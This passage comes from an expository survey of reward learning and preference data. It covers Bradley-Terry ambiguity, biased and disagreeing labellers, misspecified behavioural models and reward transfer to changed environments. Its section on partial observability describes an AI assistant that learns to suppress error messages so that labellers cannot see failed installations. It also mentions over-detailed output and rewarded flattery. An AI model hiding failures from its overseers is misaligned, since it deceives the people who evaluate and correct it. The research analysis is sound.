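The constants cause problems when software uses the scores in other ways. Suppose a developer trains two reward models and, to be cautious, takes the lower of their scores for each response. The first model gives responses A and B scores of 3 and 0, and the second gives them 1 and 2. The lower scores are 1 and 0, so A wins. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores are now 1 and 2, so B wins. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This gives the models a common convention,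 but the data still don't show whether the responses to one prompt are better than those to another.

A fixed threshold has the same weakness. If a developer blocks every response that scores below 2, whether a response gets through can depend on the unknown constant for its prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that such safety filters, and systems that route queries by score, need an extra calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. *Poolwise* (2026) studies reward models used to select responses across prompts, where a difference between constants can look like a difference in quality. Checking a model's accuracy on new comparisons between responses to the same prompt won't reveal the problem, because the constants cancel there too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require labellers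 to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would provide evidence about the constants.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Choosing between two language models requires knowing how much better one response is than the other on each prompt. The constants cancel because both models answer every prompt, but the sizes of these differences still matter. Whitfill and Slocum describe a model that fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement of 100, and does worse on two others by 0.2 each. It loses two of the three comparisons but is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best model. They also tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization and found that the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher at the end than at the start. Training therefore traded off some prompts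 against others without data on which mattered more.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, represent a language model as a set of m strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy, or the same mix of strategies, for many of them. Choosing a strategy is therefore a lottery over prompts, which raises the same problem as the risky delivery route. They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there is some intended reward for which, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, the best achievable model outscores the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real rewards are like that.

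Their practical example is backtracking, where a model stops to check and correct its reasoning. Suppose backtracking lowers the scores of nine answers out of ten by 0.1 each, because it adds unnecessary length, and raises the score of the tenth by 5, because it catches an error. It would lose nine comparisons out of ten but raise the total score by 4.1. Zhao and colleagues took 50 reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for human labellers, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the experiment measured the drawbacks of backtracking but not its benefit. A language model's choices are also only indirect evidence of what people would choose.

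## What if the people supplying the data err, see only part of what happens, or disagree?

Random mistakes in preference comparisons can be useful, because their frequency indicates how far apart two rewards are. Mistakes that lean in one direction are harmful, because collecting more data doesn't correct them. Suppose two responses are equally good by the intended reward, but one flatters the user and 60% of raters prefer it for that reason. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% implies a reward difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. After 100 answers the standard error is about 0.20, so the correct difference of 0 is two standard errors away, and an engineer might still attribute the result to chance. After 10,000 answers the estimate is still 0.41, but the standard error is 0.02, so the correct value is 20 standard errors away and the data seem to rule it out.

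To correct for the flattery, someone has to know how much it sways raters and include that in the behavioural model. If the model leaves an error out, the algorithm treats the error as part of what people want.

### When nobody knows how people err

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows nothing about how rational a person is. It models the person's policy as p(R), where R is their reward and p is a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into actions, including skill, habits and biases. The paper assumes the observer already knows the policy exactly, in every state, so more demonstrations can't help. The only remaining task is to work out which planner and reward produced it.

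With no assumptions about the planner, every reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy anyway. Suppose a porter always takes the corridor, even when patients are asleep beside it. Here are five explanations:

| What the porter wants | How the porter plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the reward is 0 everywhere) | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward |
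| To do exactly what he does (1 for each action he takes, 0 for any other) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what he does (−1 for each action he takes, 0 for any other) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Fast deliveries and undisturbed patients | Plans well, but forgets that the patients are asleep |
| Slow deliveries and disturbed patients | Plans as in the row above, but for the opposite of what he wants |

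All five pairs predict the same steps forever. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the first three as degenerate. A robot that adopted the second reward would just copy the porter, and one that adopted the last would try to wake people up. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to quantify the danger. If the worst possible shortfall from the best return is 100, whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward that fits the porter's behaviour makes the robot's shortfall at least 50.

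Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner-reward pair as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few more lines. If the shortest program for the porter's policy had a million lines, the shortest program for a degenerate pair might have a million and ten.

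For the last row of the table, we can define a reversed planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so adding two minus signs turns any explanation into one with the opposite reward and barely lengthens it. Penalising slow programs doesn't fix the method either, because the planner that follows a fixed routine runs as fast as the policy.

One weak point in the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the fourth row of the table, that row would be the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But this objection does little to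 show that simplicity can identify the intended reward, since a designer would already have to know that reward to build a language that gives it a short program.

The other weak point is their conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that the intended pair would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might represent what a person wants and how they go about getting it. The intended pair would then be as simple as any, but still roughly tied with the degenerate pairs and with its own opposite, so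 simplicity wouldn't single it out even if the conjecture were false.

The observer needs a normative assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about what people want, or about what counts as rational, that observation alone can't supply. Even a weak one helps. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can reject the explanation that the porter longs to wake patients and always fails to plan for it. Other cases need stronger assumptions. In one of their examples, a poker player with a very strong hand calls an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These explanations give her exactly opposite rewards, but in both she plans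 sensibly and makes the same call. Watching her play when she knows his cards would probably show which she wants, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave.

The same assumptions matter when a system can influence the people it learns from. If a manipulative advertisement leads people to buy a product, a system that treats every purchase as rational infers that they wanted it. To tell persuasion from manipulation, a system needs assumptions about when people choose badly.

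### Learning people's errors from tasks with known goals

One reply is that engineers can measure the planner, the process by which people turn a reward into actions. If a hospital tells porters to reach the ward as fast as they can, the reward is known, and engineers can see from the log how the porters act on it. An algorithm can learn the planner from such tasks and use it to infer the reward in tasks where the reward is unknown. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the known goals are information that the policy doesn't contain.

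Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner in this way. They also tried a version without known goals, which started from a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to the person's behaviour through training. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network only approximated exact planning, and this approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it.

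Better networks could fix that problem, but the method would still assume that porters adopt the goal the hospital gives them and make the same mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Someone who plans several moves ahead in a game may not plan that carefully with money. This normative assumption is much more modest than most, and engineers can test parts of it by comparing people's mistakes across several assigned tasks. But they can't test it on goals that nobody knows, which the method is meant to infer.

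### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Most algorithms assume a particular model of how people plan, usually a noisily rational one, and that model is usually somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It derives exact conditions under which each standard model still leads to sound conclusions when people depart from it.

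Some errors are harmless. A wrong value for the demonstrator's noise level λ, for instance, only changes the scale of the fitted rewards.

Being wrong about how far ahead people look can be much worse. In the two-room example with new rewards, staying in room A earns 1 per step, and moving from A to B earns 3. Staying in B earns 0, and moving back to A earns −2. With γ at 0.9, staying in A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving to B and staying there is worth only 3. But with λ at 1, a demonstrator who considers only the next reward has an 88% chance of leaving A at each step, and the same chance of staying in B.

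An observer who assumes that the demonstrator plans far ahead and that the reward depends only on the room can fit the data perfectly by inferring that each step in B gives about 2.2 more reward than a step in A. A robot with this learned reward goes to B and stays there, getting a return of 3 when 10 was available. A longer log makes the 2.2 estimate more precise but provides no evidence against it.

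A person's short-sightedness would have helped an observer who knew about it. Choices that ignore the future depend only on immediate rewards, so the observer could infer from the log that leaving A gives 2 more immediate reward than staying, which can't be inferred from a far-sighted person's log. *Human irrationality* found that when the algorithm has the right model of a person's bias, the person's behaviour can carry more information about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour would. It also found that treating a systematic bias as random noise can give a worse result than ignoring the data and keeping the initial guess.

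Many of the ways people depart from the standard models are systematic. For example, the models discount each further day by the same factor, γ, but psychologists find that people discount the first delay most steeply. Suppose someone values a reward t days away at its size divided by 1 + t. This person takes 6 now over 10 tomorrow, because 10/2 is only 5, but prefers 10 in eleven days to 6 in ten, because 10/12 is more than 6/11. The first choice requires a γ below 0.6 and the second requires one above 0.6, so an algorithm that assumes a constant γ has to treat one of them as a mistake. Which one it treats as a mistake depends on how often each situation appears in the log.

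### When people judge by regret

The behavioural model for preference comparisons can be wrong in a similar way. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. If nothing is left to chance,

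regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the best return available from a state. Suppose a van loses 1 per step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first about 98% of the time.

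The two models sometimes rank a pair of clips differently. In another of their examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall, just before the crash. In the other, the driver escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it doesn't include the crash.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching online workers a delivery game and its payoffs. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model fit better, with an average loss of 0.57 on comparisons held back for testing, against 0.62 for the total-reward model. Neither model predicted people closely, since a coin flip would have a loss of 0.69. This was one simple game, and the participants had learned the reward beforehand.

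The wrong model didn't always lead to bad behaviour. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models produced near-optimal policies every time. With 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, that model's policies were worse than moving at random.

They also prove that if people do judge by regret, unlimited comparisons determine the best policy, even if the answers contain no noise. If people judge by total reward instead, there is no such guarantee when a task can end early. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step of the van's journey doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but the van now earns 1 per step, so the best policy is never to arrive.

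If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, it learns each step's regret as a penalty. For the hospital robot, turning towards the lobby has a regret of about 1.7, the gap between the two routes' returns. The algorithm therefore learns a penalty of about 1.7 for that turn, even though the lobby route is only slower. If builders later block the corridor for long periods, the lobby becomes the better route, but the penalty remains.

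### When labellers see only part of what happens

A labeller with perfect judgment can still reward a failure they can't see. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software while a labeller reads the log of its commands. One of its tasks is to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the labeller can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

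Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the labeller can see the failure and −6 if the failure is hidden, while not trying is worth 0. When the log is silent, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. The labeller therefore values the silent log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller prefers the silent log to a visible error about 99% of the time, even though a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

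If installations succeed half the time, an assistant that reports errors earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average. One that hides them earns 0, but appears to the labeller to earn 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. The assistant therefore learns to hide its errors, unless the labeller believes that at least five in six silent logs come from hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, standard training finds the policy that looks best given what labellers see and believe. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best isn't the best one, and the best one doesn't look best, the learned policy must have at least one of two faults. The first is making labellers overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, as the assistant does when it hides errors. The second is giving up too much true reward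 to avoid being underestimated, as when an assistant prints pages of unwanted detail because labellers distrust a short log.

These faults arise when labellers' beliefs don't match what the system does. A labeller who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it would rate it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. Real labellers don't know the exact policy, and training keeps changing it.

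Engineers could build the labellers' beliefs into the behavioural model, but some ambiguity could remain even if they knew those beliefs exactly. Suppose a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, and the labeller considers the two equally likely. The comparisons then determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A value of 6 for both would fit the comparisons, and so would −88 for a success with errors visible and 100 for one with errors hidden. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would hide errors even though its model of the labeller was perfect.

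Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, a change to the returns is undetectable only if it adds a constant, adds something that a reward function could produce and that averages to zero under every belief the labeller might form, or does both. Sometimes no change of the second kind exists, as in the example with unwanted detail. Comparisons then determine the returns up to a constant once the algorithm takes the labeller's beliefs into account, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

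Lang and colleagues also simulated four versions of these installation tasks. Standard training missed the best policy in all four. Training that took the labeller's beliefs into account found it in three, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In these simulations, the algorithm knew the labeller's beliefs exactly. In practice, engineers would have to estimate those beliefs, which can differ from person to person.

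### When labellers disagree

The cases so far involve one intended reward, even if people express it badly, but labellers can also want different things. Suppose 70% of the answers to a comparison favour response A over response B. This could be because everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 70% of the time, or because 70% of people always pick A and the other 30% always pick B. If each answer comes from a different, anonymous person, the two populations produce data with the same distribution at any sample size. The Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of ln(70/30), about 0.85, in both cases, although this doesn't describe any individual's preferences in the second population.

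It makes sense for a developer to give everyone A in the first population, but in the second that would let down the same 30% of people every time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, that some people have no preference but have to choose anyway. If 40% always pick A and 60% choose at random, A again gets 70% of the answers. They prove that anonymous two-way choices determine only the overall lean towards A, not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people have no preference.

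Asking the same person twice distinguishes the three populations. Two answers from different people disagree 42% of the time in all three, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Two answers from the same person disagree 42% of the time if everyone is noisy, never if the population is split, and 30% of the time if 60% are tossing coins. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, provided that a person's two answers are independent given that person's fixed tendencies. People who remember their first answer would violate this condition and look more decided than they are. Letting people answer "no preference" measures the remaining quantity directly.

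When people disagree, their choices also don't show how much they care. Suppose the 70% who favour A gain 5 from getting it, while the 30% who favour B lose either 5 or 20. The average gain from A is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 in the first case and 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 in the second, so A is better in the first case and B in the second. A gets about 70% of the answers in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the average reward across people is the best target for a single policy, and that nobody can learn it from anonymous preferences. *The Sign Estimator* finds that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

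Standard training is closer to a Borda count, which scores a response by how often it beats the other responses in the dataset. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the dataset only compares A with B, A wins 60% of the time. If it compares all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The learned reward then ranks B above A, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

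A reward model can appear accurate overall while failing to represent such a conflict. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, simulates two groups with opposite preferences about five attributes of a response. The fitted model gave all five attributes weights close to zero, as if neither group cared about them. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the combined population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. In a second simulation, the within-group error grew from 1.08 to 4.32 times the combined error as the groups moved further apart. The paper proposes that developers report who their labellers are, how well the model predicts each group's preferences, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on assumptions about the mix of groups.

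### Choosing among three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that one choice from each person can reveal the mix of preferences in a population if people choose among three responses, but not if they choose between two.

Suppose half the population likes formal writing and gives a formal, a neutral and a chatty response rewards of 2, 0 and −2. The other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about style. When people choose among all three, those who like formal writing pick the formal response 87% of the time, the neutral one 12% and the chatty one 2%. The other half does the reverse. Across the population, the neutral response gets about 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if nobody cared about style.

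The general theorem, from a 2012 econometrics paper, has several conditions. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the response, and people must choose with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model. The features have to vary enough across the dataset. The weights can't be so spread out across the population that extreme values dominate, and they must be unrelated to which prompts and responses a person sees. This last condition would fail if, for example, doctors answered most of the medical questions and also had unusual views about them.

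Chidambaram and colleagues also consider asking each person many two-way questions. This works too, but the number of questions per person must grow with the number of weights, so the method is impractical for large reward models.

They tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. For the opposite pair, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on two-way choices. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%. Models trained with the personalities known in advance reached between 71% and 77%. The third option helped with the opposite pair, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed well below that level, so a mix that is identifiable can still be hard to estimate well.

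Even a perfect estimate of the mix wouldn't fully determine the average reward. Choices can't separate the scale of a person's rewards from how consistently that person chooses, so comparing how much two people care requires an assumption about how noisy each person's choices are. The theorem assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Using the average also requires deciding that it is the right target. Chidambaram and colleagues use a different one, training a single policy to minimise the loss of whichever group it serves worst. No amount of preference data can determine which of the two targets designers ought to intend.

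## When does the remaining ambiguity change what the system does?

A hospital wants to learn the porters' reward function only so that its robot will deliver medicine well. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm returns.

The best argument for not worrying about ambiguity is that very different rewards may produce the same behavior, which is often true. In the two rooms, a robot would behave identically whether it was trained on the flat reward or the one that gives 9.31 for leaving A.

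### When any fitting reward will do

Skalse and colleagues turn this argument into a precise condition. Let f be the data source, which turns a reward function into data. Let g be the use, which turns a reward function into whatever the designers want from it, such as an optimal policy. The use tolerates the source's ambiguity if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

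With unlimited data, a sound algorithm settles on a reward that fits the data as well as the true one. If the condition holds, that reward leads to the same policy as the true one, even if the two differ greatly in other ways.

The same condition can compare two data sources. If f distinguishes every pair of rewards that g distinguishes, then f is no more ambiguous than g. Sources and uses therefore belong to a single ordering with the reward function at the top, though the ordering is only partial because two sources can each distinguish rewards that the other doesn't. Anything an observer could compute from a source comes below it and inherits its ambiguity. For example, a noisily rational porter's policy follows from the Q-values, which depend only on each action's average reward, so an observer can't learn more about the reward from a log of that policy than from the Q-values.

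The table shows what unlimited data can achieve if the environment stays the same and the behavioural model is right.

| Data source | Enough to find an optimal policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips or whole trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect demonstrations that include every optimal action | Yes | No |
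| Noiseless comparisons | Not always, if chance plays a part | No |

The ranking of all policies matters because training often fails to find the best one. A perfect porter who always takes the corridor doesn't show whether the lobby or the kitchen is the better second choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if porters are noisily rational, all the rewards that fit their behavior rank every policy in the same order. In that case, the 500 numbers that the log left undetermined in the 500-location hospital make no difference to the robot there.

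Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they give only the order of the outcomes, which didn't tell the robot whether to take the delivery gamble described earlier. If every action had a certain result, the order would be enough, because the robot would only need to know which trajectory was best.

### The jammed door

Suppose the door between the two rooms jams after training, so "switch" leaves the robot where it is. The designers update the robot's transition model, and the robot computes a new policy from its learned reward.

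The rewards in this example depend only on the room and the action, so the robot collects the reward for switching just by trying the door. Both actions now lead back to the same room, which makes the future the same either way, and only the immediate rewards matter. The three rewards that fitted every log equally well now give different policies:

| Learned reward | "Switch" in room A, door working | "Switch" in room A, door jammed |
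|---|---|---|
| Flat (−0.69 for everything) | 50% | 50% |
| v(A) = 10 (stay 0.31, switch 9.31) | 50% | 99.99% |
| v(A) = −10 (stay −1.69, switch −10.69) | 50% | 0.01% |

In the second row, the reward for switching is 9 higher than for staying, so the robot switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−9)), or 99.99%. While the door worked, the extra 9 exactly offset the loss from ending up in the worse room. With the door jammed, the robot collects the 9 at every step and never incurs that loss. The designers could not have predicted this from any amount of data from the original rooms.

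A robot that optimizes the wrong learned reward can do worse than one that copies the demonstrator. Suppose the true reward is the one in the third row and the algorithm returned the one in the second. In room A, the robot pushes at the door forever and gets −10.69 per step, for a return of about −107. Staying put would give about −17, and copying the demonstrator's half-and-half policy would give about −62.

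A learned reward may not transfer to a new environment, even if it produces the demonstrator's behaviour in the old one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a common argument for learning rewards, calling the reward function inherently more transferable than the policy because a slight change in the environment can make a policy unusable without affecting the reward. That is true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but the learned reward may differ from it. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. People change their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so a model that fits their past behaviour may not predict how they will respond.

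### When only the odds change

The ambiguity can also matter after a less drastic change than a jammed door, such as a change in how often the corridor is blocked. The porters' log dates from when a trolley blocked the corridor one time in ten. It fits rewards of 9 for a clear last move and −1 for a blocked one, but it also fits 10 and −10. Suppose the trolley now blocks the corridor three times in ten. The corridor's return falls to about 6.4 under the first pair of rewards and to about 3.9 under the second. The lobby's return is still 5.4, so the robot should keep using the corridor under the first pair and switch to the lobby under the second.

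Less plausible pairs of rewards also fit the old log. If x is the reward for a clear move and y the reward for a blocked one, the log determines only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 8. The new average, 0.7x + 0.3y, could therefore be any number. For example, x = 62 and y = −478 fit the old log and make the new average −100, while x = −38 and y = 422 fit it and make the new average 100.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any choice of numbers, one for each action in each state, some reward function has the same averages as the true one under the old transitions and has the chosen numbers as its averages wherever the transitions have changed. The proof solves the same pair of equations for each action, and a solution always exists because two different sets of probabilities give two independent equations. If the transitions change in enough places, the learned reward is essentially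 unconstrained in the new environment.

The theorem applies to any source that can be computed from Q-values, including all three kinds of demonstrator. Noisy comparisons are a partial exception, because the only ambiguity they leave among trips that can occur is potential shaping, which is harmless under any transitions. The learned reward therefore still works if familiar events become more or less common, but it may fail if something new happens. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, the jammed door is new, because in the original rooms no one who tried the door stayed where they were.

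*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures how far apart the rewards that fit the data can be in the new environment. Its distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in exactly the opposite order. For the standard demonstrators, after any change in the transitions, however small, some of the rewards that fit are at distance 1 from each other.

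The paper illustrates this with a slippery grid. A robot that tries to move right goes right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each a third of the time. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1. If each leftward move gets the negative of the matching rightward reward, and straight moves up or down get 0, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where the robot doesn't slip, it goes right under the first and left under the second. An engineer who trains a robot in a simulation that is more slippery than the real floor could face this difference.

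### How much a small change can matter

A tiny change in the environment can do unlimited damage only if rewards can be enormous. For example, if the trolley's frequency rises from 10% to 11%, the average reward falls to −100 only when a clear move earns 1,088 and a blocked one earns −9,712. If the designers know that every step's reward is between −20 and 20, the new average must lie between about 7.7 and 8.1.

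The theorem also applies only if the reward depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, trying the last corridor move has a single reward whether or not the trolley is there, so the average can't be divided between the two outcomes. But people may care whether they meet the trolley. A modeller can represent this by adding a "blocked by the trolley" state and attaching the reward to it, but then the data must show when the robot or porter is in that state.

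Even when the reward doesn't depend on the next state, potential shaping remains, and it was enough to cause the trouble with the jammed door. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study this case in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They cite their earlier proof that a reward learned from one demonstrator can't be guaranteed to transfer exactly, even to slightly different transitions, unless the designers restrict which rewards are possible. Exact transfer requires knowing the reward up to a constant. But they also prove that if the possible rewards are bounded, a small change in the transitions can cause only a small loss.

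The two rooms show how this works. Suppose the door jams on only some attempts, and the learned reward is the one with v(A) = 10. The robot then chooses "switch" in room A with these probabilities:

| How often the door jams | Probability of "switch" |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| 1 time in 100 | 50.2% |
| 1 time in 10 | 52.5% |
| Half the time | 69% |
| Always | 99.99% |

If v(A) could be 10,000 instead of 10, even a door that jams once in a hundred attempts would push the probability to 99.99%. A limit on the size of the rewards therefore rules out values that no amount of data from the original rooms can rule out.

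How badly a reward transfers also depends on how much the demonstrator's actions affected what happened next. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a demonstrator gets 1 per step in one state and 0 in the other, but its actions don't affect which state comes next, so the opposite reward fits its behaviour perfectly. In a new environment where actions do affect the next state, a robot with the opposite reward earns about 4.8 less than the best achievable return. Staying in the good state forever would earn 10.

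Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward transfers well to a new environment only if most changes to the reward that matter there would also have changed the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environments. They prove that the error in a new environment can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. But if the new environment depends on something that the original environments left unidentified, the error shrinks only to a fixed minimum.

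### Looking further ahead, or starting somewhere else

Designers may also want a system to look further ahead than the people it learned from, which requires a higher discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this can be just as damaging as changing the transitions, unless actions never affect what happens next.

Its example is a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping somewhere on the way. Suppose we add 180 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 200 from the second. With γ at 0.9, the detour's return stays the same, because 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. With γ at 0.95, it changes by 180 − 0.95 × 200 = −10, which could be enough to reverse the decision. Subtracting 180 from the first leg and adding 200 to the second would instead raise the return by 10. Demonstrations made with γ at 0.9 can't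 distinguish these rewards.

Changing only the starting state is much safer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a guarantee for new starting states as trivial, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on where the agent started. The guarantee assumes the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. If the new starting states lead to states the demonstrator could never reach, the learned reward there depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

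When a language model writes a single response, the transitions never change, because each word it chooses is added to the text. A new prompt is a new starting state. But when a model runs commands or holds a conversation, what happens next depends on other software and other people, so the transitions can change after training.

### Choosing one reward to transfer

An algorithm that transfers a reward to a new environment has to choose one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers drivers who demonstrate on a test track and a car that will drive on city streets. The modeller first has to fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, for example by setting the reward of one action to zero. This assumption determines which reward the method estimates. The method then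 reduces how much estimation errors from the track affect the policy for the streets. A wrong assumption would not have changed the car's behaviour on the track, but it can on the streets, and more demonstrations on the track won't correct it.

These theorems describe what designers can't guarantee, and the worst cases often involve strange rewards that few people would believe, such as a porter valuing a blocked corridor at −478. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its analysis is worst-case and outlines a more hopeful one. If the true reward is probably simple, the algorithm prefers simple rewards, and the simple rewards that fit the data are all close to one another, then the learned reward is probably close to the true one.

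The last condition can fail with ordinary rewards. For the trolley, an algorithm that prefers simple rewards would probably choose 9 and −1, because these values treat a blocked move like any other move. That would be a mistake if the porters were afraid of hitting the trolley because it carries oxygen cylinders. The robot would then keep using the corridor if the trolley blocked it three times in ten, although the porters would have switched to the lobby.

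## How much of what a system will meet can a dataset cover?

The ambiguity in the porters' log would remain even if the log were infinite. A real log is finite and also leaves out some situations the robot will encounter. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the situations the trained system will encounter and the responses it will produce. Larger datasets usually have better coverage, which is the best reason to collect them.

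### Rare situations

Suppose one request in a million to a medical assistant comes from someone with a rare condition that makes the usual advice dangerous. The probability that a million independent requests include no such case is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If people then use the assistant a billion times, the case will come up about a thousand times.

The developer would need about three million requests for a 95% chance of having even one example, and one example would provide little information. Collecting a hundred comparisons about the condition would take about a hundred million requests. That would be enough to measure one preference probability to within about four percentage points.

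There are also many rare situations. If a thousand of them each occur about once in a million requests, a dataset of a million requests will miss about 368 of them. Together, those 368 will come up about 368,000 times in a billion uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in testing in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a chosen bad behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This lets them forecast the behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. But someone has to choose the behaviour first, so the method doesn't reveal situations nobody has thought of.

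### Combinations and new situations

Suppose requests to the medical assistant differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is pregnant or takes a blood thinner. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If every combination were equally common, a million requests would include about 61% of them. With 30 features, a million requests would include less than 0.1% of the combinations, and with 40, about one in a million.

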